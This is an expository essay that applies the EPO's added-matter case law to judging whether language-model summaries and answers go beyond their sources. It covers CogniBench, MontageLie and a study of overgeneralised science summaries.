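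The procedure depends on the counter-reading being realistic, because a language model asked for one can nearly always invent something, such as a lens frame in two pieces. An evaluator should therefore store the counter-reading with the verdict, so that someone who knows the field can reject contrived ones. The procedure adapts the case law and needs testing on labelled examples before anyone relies on it.

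### CogniBench and circumstantial evidence

*CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) already uses a legal standard to judge inferences, one drawn from the law of evidence. It separates factual statements, which restate the source, from cognitive statements, which infer, explain or evaluate, and compares cognitive statements to circumstantial evidence. A witness who felt the rain gives direct evidence that it rained, while one who saw passengers board a train with wet umbrellas gives circumstantial evidence, because the court has to infer the rain.

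They derive three criteria from this body of law:

- A statement is *rational* if a reader could reasonably believe it, even without support in the source. They consider this enough for a fictional character in a chat app.
- It is *grounded* if it also follows logically and reasonably from the source. They want at least this from an ordinary assistant.
- It is *unequivocal* if no other reasonable interpretation exists. They want this from systems that make medical, judicial or trading decisions. The criterion comes from *R v Villaroman*, a 2016 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, under which circumstantial evidence can support a conviction only if guilt is the only reasonable inference.

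Annotators apply the criteria in order and stop at the first one that a statement fails. A statement is "misleading" if it fails the first criterion, "speculative" if it meets only the first, "reliable" if it meets the first two, and "unequivocal" if it meets all three. Tang and colleagues also had annotators choose directly among the four labels. Agreement was 91.51% with this method and 96.19% with the stepwise decisions, so the steps reduced disagreement by more than half. They also reduced questions and corrections from 25 to 13 per 500 statements. The agreement figures appear to be raw percentages, which tend to be high when one label is very common, but the results are still useful evidence for splitting a hard judgment into ordered steps, as the counter-reading procedure does.

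The benchmark contains 2,516 labelled sentences from 179 conversations about Wikipedia passages, most of them written by GPT-4. Two trained annotators reviewed each sentence, and a third review settled disagreements. They found 13.9% of the factual statements unsupported, and labelled 62.2% of the cognitive statements speculative and 2.6% misleading. Tang and colleagues count both speculative and misleading statements as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 64.8% for cognitive statements, 4.6 times the rate for factual ones.

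That ratio depends on which tier a statement has to reach. If "rational" were enough, only the 2.6% would fail, and the models would look more reliable at inferring than at restating. If every statement had to be unequivocal, at least 64.8% would fail. The models are now old, but the position of the errors probably still matters. Cognitive statements grew from 15% of the first turns to 50% of the last, and the unsupported ones clustered at the beginnings and ends of replies. An evaluator who samples only first replies will see few of them.

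The results for automatic detectors need care too. Tang and colleagues report that existing detectors struggle with cognitive statements, and one trained on an earlier dataset, RAGTruth, fell from an F1 score of 45.3 on factual hallucinations to 11.2 on cognitive ones. But GPT-4 with a simple prompt rose from 46.8 to 66.0. High scores are easier to get when errors are common. A detector that flagged every cognitive statement would catch all the errors with 64.8% precision:

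F1 = 2 × 0.648 × 1 ÷ (0.648 + 1) ≈ 0.79

That is better than the 73.8 of CogniDet, the detector Tang and colleagues trained, and slightly below the 81.9 of their GPT-4 labelling pipeline. The comparison is approximate because they weight sentences by length.

### "Unequivocal" and "unambiguously derivable"

CogniBench's top tier and the gold standard look very similar, since both exclude any statement that has a reasonable alternative. The EPO's instructions on novelty use the language of criminal trials. Under *Implicit disclosure and parameters*, an examiner objects that an earlier document inevitably leads to the claimed result only if there is "no reasonable doubt" about the document's practical effect.

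The main difference is that a criminal court has to find out what happened, while a patent examiner has to find out what a text disclosed on a certain date. The court may draw on general experience of how people behave, but the examiner may use general experience only to explain the text. The wet umbrellas meet neither standard, because wet snow would have had the same effect, but they might well satisfy the grounded tier. Patent law would treat much of that tier as added matter, because the content is merely obvious or likely.

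CogniBench's annotators were also probably more lenient than an EPO Board would be. In one source, critics found parts of a video game predictable and dated. The output adds that this "had an impact on the overall experience for players", which the annotators labelled unequivocal, reasoning that dated gameplay inevitably affects the experience. But plenty of players enjoy dated games, and the source reports only the criticism.

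In another example, a shop selling mostly alcohol admits only people over 21 or those accompanied by an adult over 25. The output says that the policy helps prevent underage customers from accessing the products. The annotators called this unequivocal because it is the only reasonable interpretation of the policy's aim. But the statement is about the policy's effect, which may be very small if the shop never checks ages. Step 4 of the counter-reading procedure would catch this because it requires the evaluator to describe a situation where the statement is false.

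The top tier is stricter than patent law in one respect, because it excludes subjective wording. Annotators therefore rated a sentence calling a state highway "an important transportation route" as only "reliable". A patent examiner might ignore the word "important" if it conveyed no technical information.

### Marking inferences as inferences

Such a strict test flags plausible inferences, which people often want. Tang and colleagues point out that a medical system has to draw diagnostic conclusions as well as repeat symptoms. In one of their conversations, a user with a cool garden asks whether a moringa tree will flower there. According to the source, the tree doesn't tolerate frost. The model's answer includes advice to grow it in a large container and move it indoors in the colder months. This advice is added matter because the source doesn't mention containers, but it is probably the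 most useful sentence in the answer.

The advice is useful, as the objection says, but that doesn't justify treating it as part of the source. A model can present an inference as its own, which a patent applicant cannot do, because a patent claim can't be qualified with "probably". For example, the model could write, "The article doesn't mention containers, but because the tree can't survive frost, I suggest growing it in one that you can bring indoors." An evaluator can label such sentences "marked inference" and leave them out of the count of added matter.

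The label must make clear that the inference comes from the model. "The manufacturer probably chose stainless steel to prevent rust" doesn't do this, because a reader could think the "probably" came from the manufacturer's own documents. "The note suggests that rust was a concern" is worse, since it attributes the guess to the source. Any source facts that the inference relies on must actually appear in the source, and the inference should at least meet CogniBench's grounded criterion. The advice about the container meets it because it follows sensibly from the tree's sensitivity to frost.

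The evaluator should also report how many marked inferences an output contains. Otherwise a model could avoid every penalty by labelling its inventions as suggestions. Some users, such as a lawyer who wants to know only what a contract contains, may not want inferences. For them, the evaluator can count a marked inference as a failure to follow instructions rather than as added matter.

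## Combined statements, extracted details and dropped conditions

A model can go beyond its source without adding new details. It can combine two details that the source keeps separate, take a result out of the example it came from, or drop a condition. Every piece of the resulting statement is in the source, so a method that checks each piece separately tends to pass it.

Patent examiners often see such changes because applicants who have to narrow a claim search the application for details to add. xepc.eu's *GL H V 3.2.1 Intermediate generalisations*, a copy of a section of the EPO's Guidelines, warns examiners not to treat an application as a "reservoir" of features that applicants can combine at will.

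This invented data sheet leaves room for all three changes:

> The varnish is suitable for oak, pine, beech, birch and ash, and for floors. It goes on with a brush, a roller, a cloth or a spray gun. In one test, a workshop in Leeds sprayed a thin coat onto a pine door and left the door in a room heated to 30 °C, where the varnish dried in 20 minutes. For floors, the varnish needs the hardener mixed in first.

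A model summarises it as follows:

> The varnish is for brushing onto oak. It dries in 20 minutes and is suitable for floors.

Decomposition splits the summary into four statements: the varnish is for oak, it is for brushing, it dries in 20 minutes, and it is suitable for floors. A checker that looks for a matching passage will probably find one for each, so the summary scores 4/4. But someone who relies on the summary may think the makers intended the varnish mainly for oak, expect a door in a cold garage to dry in 20 minutes, and varnish a floor without the hardener.

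### Items from separate lists

Two lists of ten options give 100 possible pairs, but an application that contains both lists usually discloses none of those pairs individually. In T 727/00, which appears in xepc.eu's *CLR II E 1.6.2 Selection from two lists*, a Board said that an application might "conceptually" comprise a pair without disclosing it in that particular form. IPKat (2020) explains that an applicant can normally choose an item from one list but can't combine items from several lists unless the application discloses the combination elsewhere.

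The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of listed features. The amended claim in T 2363/10, a case in xepc.eu's *CLR II E 1.6.1 Combination of features pertaining to separate embodiments*, combined features from six of 143 bullet points. There are about 10.7 billion ways to choose six items from 143. The application said that an apparatus could have any of the listed features, but the Board found nothing that would lead a reader to those six.

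Lawyers use "pointer" for a passage that leads the reader to a combination. Just Patent Law's *T 1261/21* (2024) reproduces a Board's definition of a pointer as an explicit or implicit hint towards the combination, typically an example that falls within it. The patent in that case concerned heating fats to remove odours. The application listed seven fats, three time ranges and three minimum temperatures, which makes 63 combinations, not counting mixtures of fats. The patent owner had chosen cocoa butter, 80 to 480 minutes, and at least 235 °C.

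The Board allowed this because the application's first example heated cocoa butter to 240, 250 and 260 °C for two, four and six hours, all within the chosen limits. The description also opened with the statement that the invention was based on cocoa butter. The opponents objected that the chosen time range was not the narrowest one, but the Board did not require the example to match the new limits exactly.

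The Board also distinguished the list of fats from the lists of times and temperatures. Palm oil and cocoa butter are separate alternatives, whereas a range of 80 to 480 minutes lies inside a range of 60 to 600. A list is "convergent" when each option narrows the one before it, as in IPKat's example, which starts with a cheesecake, preferably a chocolate one. The Boards are more willing to allow a selection from a convergent list because it makes a feature more specific without choosing between separate alternatives.

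Boards have disagreed about how much more willing to be to accept combinations from convergent lists. According to the EPO's *1.6.2 Selections from two lists*, a chapter of its case-law digest, the Board in T 1621/16 set two conditions for such combinations. The application must contain a pointer, and the combination must not bring an undisclosed technical contribution. The Board in T 1937/17 rejected the second condition because it came from the special rule in G 1/93 for features that an owner can neither keep nor remove. The Board in the cocoa butter case agreed with that criticism but still wanted a pointer. In T 1133/21, a Board added that convergent lists do not give a patent owner "carte blanche" to mix their contents.

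A statement of preference can serve as a pointer too. The application in T 45/12, another case in the EPO's digest, consistently described one diabetes drug as preferred and listed several partners for it, so choosing a partner required only one selection. But the Board in T 407/10 did not let an applicant combine several preferred features with one that the application had not described as preferred. In T 1799/12, the application pointed away from the square or rectangular base the applicant wanted, because it described shapes without corners.

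An evaluator can't infer a preference from the order of a list alone. The application in T 1259/16 gave several maximum levels for two impurities. The Board found that extreme purity was impractical and uneconomical, so lower wasn't always better and the levels were just alternatives.

The Boards have also disagreed about whether a pair made by taking one item from each of two long lists can ever be disclosed without a pointer. In an early decision, T 12/81, the Board said that such a pair "can" count as new. The Board in T 783/09 took this to leave room for exceptions and accepted 44 combinations as individually disclosed. The Board in T 1710/09 read "can" as "is to" and worried that the looser reading would make decisions inconsistent.

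*Does selecting from multiple lists automatically add matter?*, an article by the law firm Wilson Gunn, describes a recent decision, *T 1462/24*, on a patent for dimethyl fumarate to treat multiple sclerosis at 480 mg a day. The application mentioned both the disease and the dose, but its paragraph on doses was general and its list narrowed towards about 720 mg. The Board revoked the patent because it found no link in the application between 480 mg and multiple sclerosis. It also confirmed that selecting from lists does not automatically add matter. Whether it does depends on whether the application presents the items as equal alternatives and whether it contains a pointer.

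Suppose a model summarises that application and writes that the dose for multiple sclerosis is 480 mg a day. A splitter could divide this into two statements, that the drug treats multiple sclerosis and that the daily dose is 480 mg. Both have a basis in the application, so the score is 2/2. If the splitter kept the disease and the dose together, the checker could detect that the application doesn't link them. The score therefore depends partly on how the splitter divides the sentence.

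Whether the source supports a pair also depends on how its lists relate to each other. Let W(a, b) mean that method b works on wood a. The varnish data sheet could mean either of these:

∀a ∀b W(a, b): every method works on every wood.

∀a ∃b W(a, b): for every wood there is at least one method that works.

Only the first reading supports brushing the varnish onto oak. With varnish, most readers would choose that reading, because nothing suggests that some woods need a particular tool. The Board in T 1581/12 reasoned similarly about a list of protein sequences and a list of fragment lengths. A skilled person would understand that the lengths applied to every sequence, so combining one length with two sequences only limited the original disclosure.

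Patent law does not always accept a general statement that features may be combined, as in the case with 143 bullet points. An evaluator can usually be more lenient. "You can brush the varnish onto oak" should pass because it names one permitted use, but "The varnish is for brushing onto oak" should fail because it presents one of the 20 possible pairs of method and wood (5 × 4) as the intended use.

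To check a combined statement, the evaluator should write down the details it joins and look for a source passage that joins them. The passage could be an example, a stated preference, or a sentence saying that every item in one list applies to every item in another. Without such a passage, the statement fails even if each detail has its own supporting sentence.

### Details taken out of an example

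Applicants often need something narrower than their general definition of the invention but don't want to limit themselves to one example, so they take a feature from the example and leave out the rest. The result is called an intermediate generalisation because it lies between the general definition and the example. *Intermediate generalisations*, Murnane's review for European patent attorneys, traces the term to 1992, although it did not appear in the EPO's Guidelines until 2012.

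The usual test comes from two decisions. Under T 1067/97, as Murnane quotes it, an applicant may extract a feature only if it has no "clearly recognisable functional or structural relationship" with the features left out. T 714/00 is a standard citation for the other common wording, that the extracted feature must not be "inextricably linked" with the rest. The EPO's *1.9. Intermediate generalisations* lists many later decisions that use one or both wordings. It also lists T 962/98, which requires the skilled person to recognise "without any doubt" that the extracted feature applies more generally.

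In *T 66/07* (K's Law, 2010), a patent owner wanted to raise the lower limit of a reaction temperature from 50 to 100 °C and relied on the boiling points in the examples. Those examples used water, but the patent claims also covered mixtures of water and other solvents. A mixture's boiling point depends on what is in it, so the Board did not allow the owner to apply 100 °C to all the mixtures.

xepc.eu's *CLR II E 1.9 Intermediate generalisations* summarises T 500/11, in which the amendment also took one number, a chromium content of 550 parts per million, from an example with several other specific values. The Board allowed it because adding chromium to silicon was enough to make the reaction more selective, whatever the other values were. The lead alloy decision had allowed a calcium figure for much the same reason.

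In *T 1762/21* (2024), the EPO explained more fully what makes a link inextricable. Hologic's patent covered a breast-imaging system in which an X-ray tube moves around the breast. The picture blurs if the point from which the X-rays appear to come moves during an exposure, so a controller shifts that point inside the tube in the direction opposite to the tube's movement. The point then seems to stay still.

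The example in the application also had a scatter grid, a filter, a collimator (which shapes the beam), a glass vacuum tube, a heated filament and a motor-driven rotating anode. The amended patent claim omitted all of them. Siemens, the opponent, argued that these parts belonged to the disclosed system and that the rotating anode affected imaging because it prevented overheating.

The Board asked whether a skilled person would have considered the omitted features "necessary for achieving the effect associated with the added features". If so, omitting them would imply that the retained features were sufficient, which the application had not stated. The effect here was a sharper image through control of the focal spot. The anode's motor helped the machine run but did not contribute to that effect, so Hologic could omit it. The Board also dismissed the objection that the patent claim now covered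 machines the application had never described, because the rule concerns information, not the scope of protection.

Bryers (2024), in *T 1762/21*, called this a softening of the EPO's practice and wondered whether it would remain an outlier. It has since gained support from a case about a toilet bowl, reported in Just Patent Law's *T 0824/23* (2026). The Board quoted the same test and added that the "mere context" of a feature does not matter. The patent owner could specify how two surfaces of the bowl met without also specifying the system that supplies the flush water.

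In the varnish example, the test separates details that the source combines in a single phrase. A reader who knows anything about varnish will realise that a thin coat and a room at 30 °C help it dry in 20 minutes, so these details are linked to that effect, but the workshop's location in Leeds is not. This is a proper use of background knowledge because it explains why the sentence mentions the temperature and adds no facts to it.

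Decomposition can't help here because "it dries in 20 minutes" is already a single statement, and it scores 1/1 if the checker accepts the workshop's result as support. Entailment can also pass it, for a reason that becomes clear if F stands for applying the varnish, C for the conditions and E for drying in 20 minutes:

F ∧ C ∧ E ⊨ F ∧ E

(F ∧ C → E) ⊭ (F → E)

As with the nail and the fastener, the first line is a report and the second is a rule. Varnish that dries in 20 minutes under certain conditions may not do so under others. A checker that treats the summary's sentence as a report will pass it, but a customer will read it as a rule.

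To check the recombined statement, the evaluator goes back to the passage that supplied the detail and lists everything attached to it there. For each item the output omits, the evaluator asks whether the chosen reader would think the result depends on it. "Dries in 20 minutes in a thin coat at 30 °C" passes. "Dried in 20 minutes in one test" is weaker, but the customer can at least tell from it that other conditions may give other results.

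Sometimes the source doesn't indicate whether a detail matters, and the Boards have treated such cases inconsistently. In T 461/05, the Board saw no reason why the omitted features would be necessary and allowed the amendment. In T 273/10, the Board refused the amendment because nothing indicated that the omitted features were optional. T 886/15, also in the EPO's chapter, concerned features taken from drawings. Neither the drawings nor the text explained what the features did, so the Board could not tell whether they were linked and did not accept the drawings as a basis. Murnane concludes that the answer depends on what the whole application teaches and that these tests are not simple yes-or-no tests.

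The stricter default makes sense for model output that a reader will act on, since a model can usually keep the doubtful detail by adding a few words. An evaluator should relax the default when another passage shows that the detail is optional. The Guidelines give the example of a heddle (a part of a loom) with a spindle-shaped eyelet. The applicant could leave out the shape because the general description mentioned others, such as an ellipse.

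### Events in a different order

The order of details can also link them. In T 25/03, the Board refused a patent claim that used some steps from a sequence the application presented as essential to the result. A summary can similarly keep every event in a story but change which events caused which.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether evaluators notice when true statements are arranged to mislead. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, the couple break up, and Amy later goes out with John. A misleading version describes the same events but puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

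Zheng and colleagues started with 1,303 summaries of novels and television episodes, which they treated as correct. The sources averaged about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events and had the model write them up as a new story, one at a time, telling it to present each event as happening after the last. They made four versions of each summary, each with a different level of shuffling, from heavy to slight. Two people checked a sample of 50 sets and found that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of the shuffled versions, depending on the level.

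The degree of shuffling is the share of all pairs of events that are in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

Three events form three pairs. If the order changes from "violence, break-up, outing" to "outing, violence, break-up", two of the three pairs are in the wrong order, so the degree is 2/3, or 0.67.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well each evaluator separated correct summaries from shuffled ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the chance that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen correct summary a higher score than a randomly chosen shuffled one. Guessing gives 50%.

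| Evaluator | What it checks | Heavily shuffled | Barely shuffled | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | Single facts | 50.85% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| Qwen3 32B | The whole summary | 65.80% | 59.24% | 63.49% |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole summary | 68.77% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | Single facts and their order | 69.06% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

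FActScore did no better than guessing. This follows almost directly from its design, which gives a misleading story about Amy 3/3 if its three events are true. The GPT-4o mini results are more informative. The model did nearly 14 points better when it read the whole summary than when it checked separate facts. The prompts also differed, but splitting the summary into facts probably explains most of the gap.

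DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It divides facts into events and descriptions, checks each one against the source, and then compares the order of the supported events in the source and in the summary:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Here S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the share of descriptions that it supports, S_EO is one minus the shuffle degree, and α is the share of facts that are events. The misleading story about Amy has only events, all supported, so its score is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.67) = 0.33.

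DoveScore does check recombined text, but it beats a whole-summary judge by only one point on average and does slightly worse than that judge on the barely shuffled stories. The only link it checks between facts is the order of events, which doesn't change if a summary attaches a dose to the wrong disease or omits the temperature of a room. The models in the test were small or are now old, and stronger judges may well do better with the whole text. But even a stronger judge can't recover a link from a list of separate facts if the splitter has removed it.

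### Conditions that disappear

An applicant may also want to delete a feature from the general definition of the invention. For many years the Boards had a test for this too. In T 331/87, according to the EPO's *1.4. Removal or replacement of features from a claim*, a Board held that removing or replacing a feature might be allowable if the skilled person would directly and unambiguously recognise three things:

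1. The application did not explain the feature as essential.
2. The feature was not indispensable for the invention to work, given the technical problem it was meant to solve.
3. The change did not require real modifications to other features to compensate for it.

Lawyers call this the essentiality test or the three-point test. Boards often applied it until 2012 but rarely do now, although the April 2025 Guidelines still contained a modified version.

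In T 415/91, a case Murnane discusses, an applicant wanted to remove the limitation to three-phase current from a patent claim to a vehicle's power supply. The application used "three-phase" about 200 times and mentioned no other number of phases. The Board found no suggestion that three phases were only an example, and a general opening sentence about power supplies was not enough to support the broader claim.

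An author can write "three-phase" 200 times without ever calling it essential, and an engineer may know that a similar circuit would work with another number of phases. Deleting "three-phase" might then satisfy all three points, but it fails the gold standard because the application never discloses that another number would work.

This is essentially why the Boards lost confidence in the test. According to the Kluwer Patent Blog, the Board in T 1852/13 said that the test could lead to a different result from the gold standard and that nobody should use it any more. According to xepc.eu's *CLR II E 1.4.4.C Decisions criticising the three-point test*, the Board in T 910/03 had already criticised the second point, which separates technical features that contribute to the invention's function from those that don't. The Enlarged Board had rejected that distinction when dealing with priority.

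Just Patent Law (2025) collects later comments on the test. The Board in T 437/17 called it "superfluous, unnecessary and misleading". Other comments were milder. The Board in T 1462/14 said that meeting the conditions was not conclusive, and the Board in T 2095/12 accepted that the test could help in certain circumstances but was not always suitable for intermediate generalisations.

The breast-imaging decision and the second point both concern what is necessary for an effect, but they differ in what the application already discloses. In an intermediate generalisation, the application already defines the invention in general terms without the omitted features. The reader therefore knows that the invention can exist without a rotating anode, and the only question is whether the newly added feature depends on it. When an applicant deletes a feature from the general definition itself, the reader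 has not learned from the application that the invention can exist without that feature, so a judgment that it is technically unnecessary comes from outside the application.

The same distinction is useful for LLM judges. A judge asked whether an omitted condition is essential may answer from its training. For example, it may accept the omission because it has learned that most modern varnishes work on floors without a hardener. It is better to ask the judge whether a reader would learn from the source that the statement holds without the condition. A reader wouldn't learn that from the data sheet, so "suitable for floors" fails.

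A checker that works statement by statement is likely to miss the dropped condition because the data sheet contains the words "suitable for floors". Once it finds those words, it can score the statement 1/1 without reading the sentence about the hardener.

To catch dropped conditions, an evaluator who has found a supporting passage therefore has to search the rest of the source for anything that restricts it, such as "if", "only", "before", "except", a dose, a date or a group of people. The evaluator then adds the restriction to the passage and compares the result with what the model wrote. With these checks, the varnish summary scores 0/3, failing on the pair, the drying time and the floors, compared with 4/4 under decomposition.

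### Overgeneralised science

Research summaries are a good place to look for dropped conditions, because nearly every finding has conditions. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical journals.

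They looked for three changes. The first replaced a statement about a specific or quantified group with a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second changed a result from the past tense to the present, which extends it beyond the people in the study. The third turned a finding into a recommendation. As an added-matter examiner would, they checked only whether the new conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was true or scientifically justified.

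The table shows results for the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of the abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so each figure is 20 percentage points lower than the percentage of summaries that contained one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 4% |

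Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse and, across all four, nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. A more specific instruction, such as "keep every dose, duration and comparison group", might work better, but that also needs testing.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of the full articles by three systems (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds ratio for generalising was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to generalise, but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, a ratio of 4.85 would mean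 that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so good summaries evidently don't have to generalise.

The study measures grammar more directly than lost conditions. A sentence's tense doesn't show whether it keeps the dose, the duration and the patients. One of the listed overgeneralisations, which many readers would consider harmless, changes "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase" in a finding about coffee and heartbeats. The rates are therefore only a rough guide to how many summaries would fail the link test. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of the ten models in March 2025, so applying the figures to the models of late 2026 would require new measurements.

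### Which conditions a summary can drop

One objection to all these checks is that every summary drops conditions, since one that kept them all would be a copy of the source. An evaluator who counted each omission as added matter would fail every summary, including those written by experts.

The link test addresses this by distinguishing between omissions. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, the original conclusion was that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking metformin or basal insulin. It also included the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients.

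| Dropped detail | What the reader may now believe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | The benefit doesn't depend on the dose | Changes the information |
| Over 26 weeks | The benefit lasts | Changes the information |
| Better than a placebo | The drug may be as good as other treatments | Changes the information if the reader is choosing a treatment |
| With or without metformin or insulin | The result covers patients in both groups, as the original says | Only shortens |
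| No effect on body mass index | Nothing new about blood sugar | Only shortens |

The word "safe" is a separate problem because the quoted conclusion doesn't mention safety. An evaluator would have to look for support elsewhere in the abstract.

An omission that only shortens a summary can still be a fault. A doctor might want to know that the drug didn't affect patients' weight, and the summary could lose marks on a test of completeness for leaving that out. But the summary contains nothing that the source doesn't support, so the omission shouldn't be counted as added matter.

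Keeping the linked conditions takes less space than the objection implies. The original conclusion has 43 words, and the model's version has 18. This sentence keeps the conditions in 23 words: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) controlled blood sugar better than placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes."

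## How examiners apply the rule and how strict patent offices are

All these checks leave doubtful cases, such as an example whose conditions may or may not matter. Patent offices deal with them partly through procedure. The applicant has to show where an amendment comes from, and the examiner has a set response if the explanation isn't convincing. Offices also differ in how much they accept, so an evaluator of model output can choose how strict to be.

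### From a marked change to an objection

European examiners follow the EPO's *Guidelines for Examination in the European Patent Office* (2026), which the Office revises every year. Part H covers amendments. Until the 2023 edition, its section *Allowability of amendments under Art. 123(2)* included an example about a rubber composition made of several ingredients. If the applicant tries to add that a further ingredient may be present, the examiner normally objects. The change list in the EPO's *Guidelines for Examination* (2024) shows that the Office then broke up that section. The list gives no new location for the rubber example, but the rule behind it is the same.

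Suppose the application describes a mixture of rubber, sulphur, carbon black and "the usual additives", and the applicant now wants to mention wax.

Before the examiner assesses an amendment, the applicant must identify each change and name its basis in the application as filed, under Rule 137(4) of the Convention's regulations. According to the EPO's *Procedure for amendments to documents*, the indication is specific enough if the examiner can assess the amendment from the named passages without looking further. "See the description as filed" is generally not specific enough. Here the applicant might mark the word "wax" and cite the line about the usual additives.

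If the applicant names no basis for an amendment, the examiner can ask the applicant to supply one within a month. If the applicant doesn't answer in time, the Office treats the application as withdrawn, as xepc.eu's *Rule 137(4) applies* explains. But once the Office has proposed a text for grant, examiners generally object if the basis isn't apparent, according to the 2023 wording of the EPO's *Amendments filed in reply to a Rule 71(3) communication*.

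An applicant who cites a basis for an amendment has complied with Rule 137(4), even if the examiner later decides that the basis can't support the amendment. The Office gives the example of citing a schematic drawing for a feature that appears only there.

The examiner then compares the amended text with the whole filing. Under the EPO's *Allowability of amendments*, an amendment fails if the overall change, "whether by way of addition, alteration or excision", gives the skilled person information that the application didn't. The wax fails this test because the application doesn't single it out from other additives, even though a rubber chemist may know that wax is a common one.

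Part H-V of the Guidelines gives examples of other kinds of change. In xepc.eu's *Alteration, excision or addition of text in the description*, an application describes a laminated panel with an outer layer of polyethylene. The applicant normally can't change the layer to polypropylene or leave it out, because either would produce a different panel. The older edition also had an example of an apparatus "mounted on resilient supports". The applicant could specify helical springs only if a skilled person would see them in the drawings, and even then only for the version in the drawing.

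xepc.eu's *Inclusion of additional features* lists three arguments that don't help an applicant: that an added combination is "not inconsistent" with the description, that it is "reasonably plausible", or that it is "obvious" from the application. An evaluator could usefully search an LLM judge's explanations for similar phrases, since a judge that passes a statement because it is consistent with the source has applied the wrong test.

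An examiner who objects must give reasons. The applicant can reply with arguments, another passage from the application, or evidence of what skilled people knew. In the rubber case, a textbook showing that most manufacturers use wax probably won't help, for the same reason that "very common" separators didn't help the owner of the plastics patent. Because a reply may fail, applicants often file fallback versions, called auxiliary requests, in order of preference. The obvious fallback here is "the usual additives", which the application discloses. If no version is allowable, the examining division refuses the application, and the applicant can appeal.

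Much of this procedure suits model evaluation. The evaluator can require the model to cite a passage for every statement, precisely enough that a checker doesn't have to search for it, and can record separately whether a citation exists and whether it supports the statement. A model that cites a 40-page report without a page number doesn't meet the citation requirement, even if the report supports the statement. The checker still has to look beyond the cited passage for conditions that restrict it, because a model is unlikely to cite a sentence that undermines its statement.

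### Softer wording and the same standard

A passage that contains an amendment's words may not be enough to support it. Just Patent Law's *T 1363/12* (2015) reproduces a decision about an application that described a cabinet with an opening and a top plate. In the original claim, a reinforcement in the opening supported and strengthened the top plate. The applicant changed this to a reinforcement that joined the front and rear walls and strengthened the cabinet.

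The applicant could point to the phrase "to reinforce the strength of the cabinet", but the next sentence and the end of the same paragraph made clear that the purpose was to strengthen the top plate. The amended patent claim also covered a reinforcement set below the top plate without touching it, which the application never described. The Board dismissed the appeal.

IPcopy's *EPO & Added Matter* reports that the EPO softened its Guidelines in November 2014 after applicants complained that it was becoming too strict. Under the new text, examiners were to focus on what a document "really disclosed" to a technical reader, and not to give disproportionate weight to the structure of the original patent claims. Amendments also did not need literal support. These points came from two Board decisions, T 2619/11 and T 667/08.

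The Board in T 1363/12 held that the standard had not changed. The Guidelines don't bind the Boards, and the Office can't alter the Enlarged Board's test by rewriting them. The Board also held that T 2619/11 had not introduced a test of what an application "really disclosed". In that case, the Board had found that the examining division concentrated too much on how the original patent claims referred to one another, and had then reached its own conclusion by asking what was directly and unambiguously disclosed. The Board in T 1363/12 accepted that a lenient rule might benefit applicants but considered this irrelevant.

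Conor Boyce, a reader of IPcopy's article, thought the applicant had misused T 2619/11. He took the decision to mean only that examiners should not be obtuse and should consider what a text means as well as what it literally states. His reading seems right and is compatible with T 1363/12. The cabinet amendment had literal support but failed because of what the passage meant.

Model developers can run into a similar problem when they revise a rubric. An instruction such as "don't be pedantic" may be intended to stop a judge from rejecting paraphrases, but the judge may start accepting guesses as well. After any change of wording, the evaluator should rescore an old set of labelled examples. If the pass rate rises, the judge may be applying a different standard, which would make the new scores not comparable with the old ones.

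### Who has to prove what

During examination, it is mainly up to the applicant to show a basis for an amendment. After grant, an opponent normally has to make a case against the patent first. But once there is serious doubt about an amendment, the owner usually has to answer it, as in the plastics and steel cases.

The Boards have disagreed about how certain they need to be. In T 383/88, a Board rejected the balance of probabilities, under which a fact only has to be more likely than not. It wanted a standard equivalent to "beyond reasonable doubt", because applicants could otherwise use doubtful evidence of common general knowledge to get amendments allowed. In T 1138/20, a Board held more generally that there is only one standard of proof, which is whether the deciding body is convinced after weighing the evidence.

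The 2026 Guidelines have moved towards this second view. Reddie & Grose report that the Office has generally replaced references to the balance of probabilities with the "free evaluation of evidence". This change concerns disputed facts, such as whether a textbook was available on a certain date or whether engineers in a field always used weight percent. An amendment must still be unambiguously derivable, not just probably derivable. If a skilled person could realistically read the application in another way, the amendment fails, however good the evidence is.

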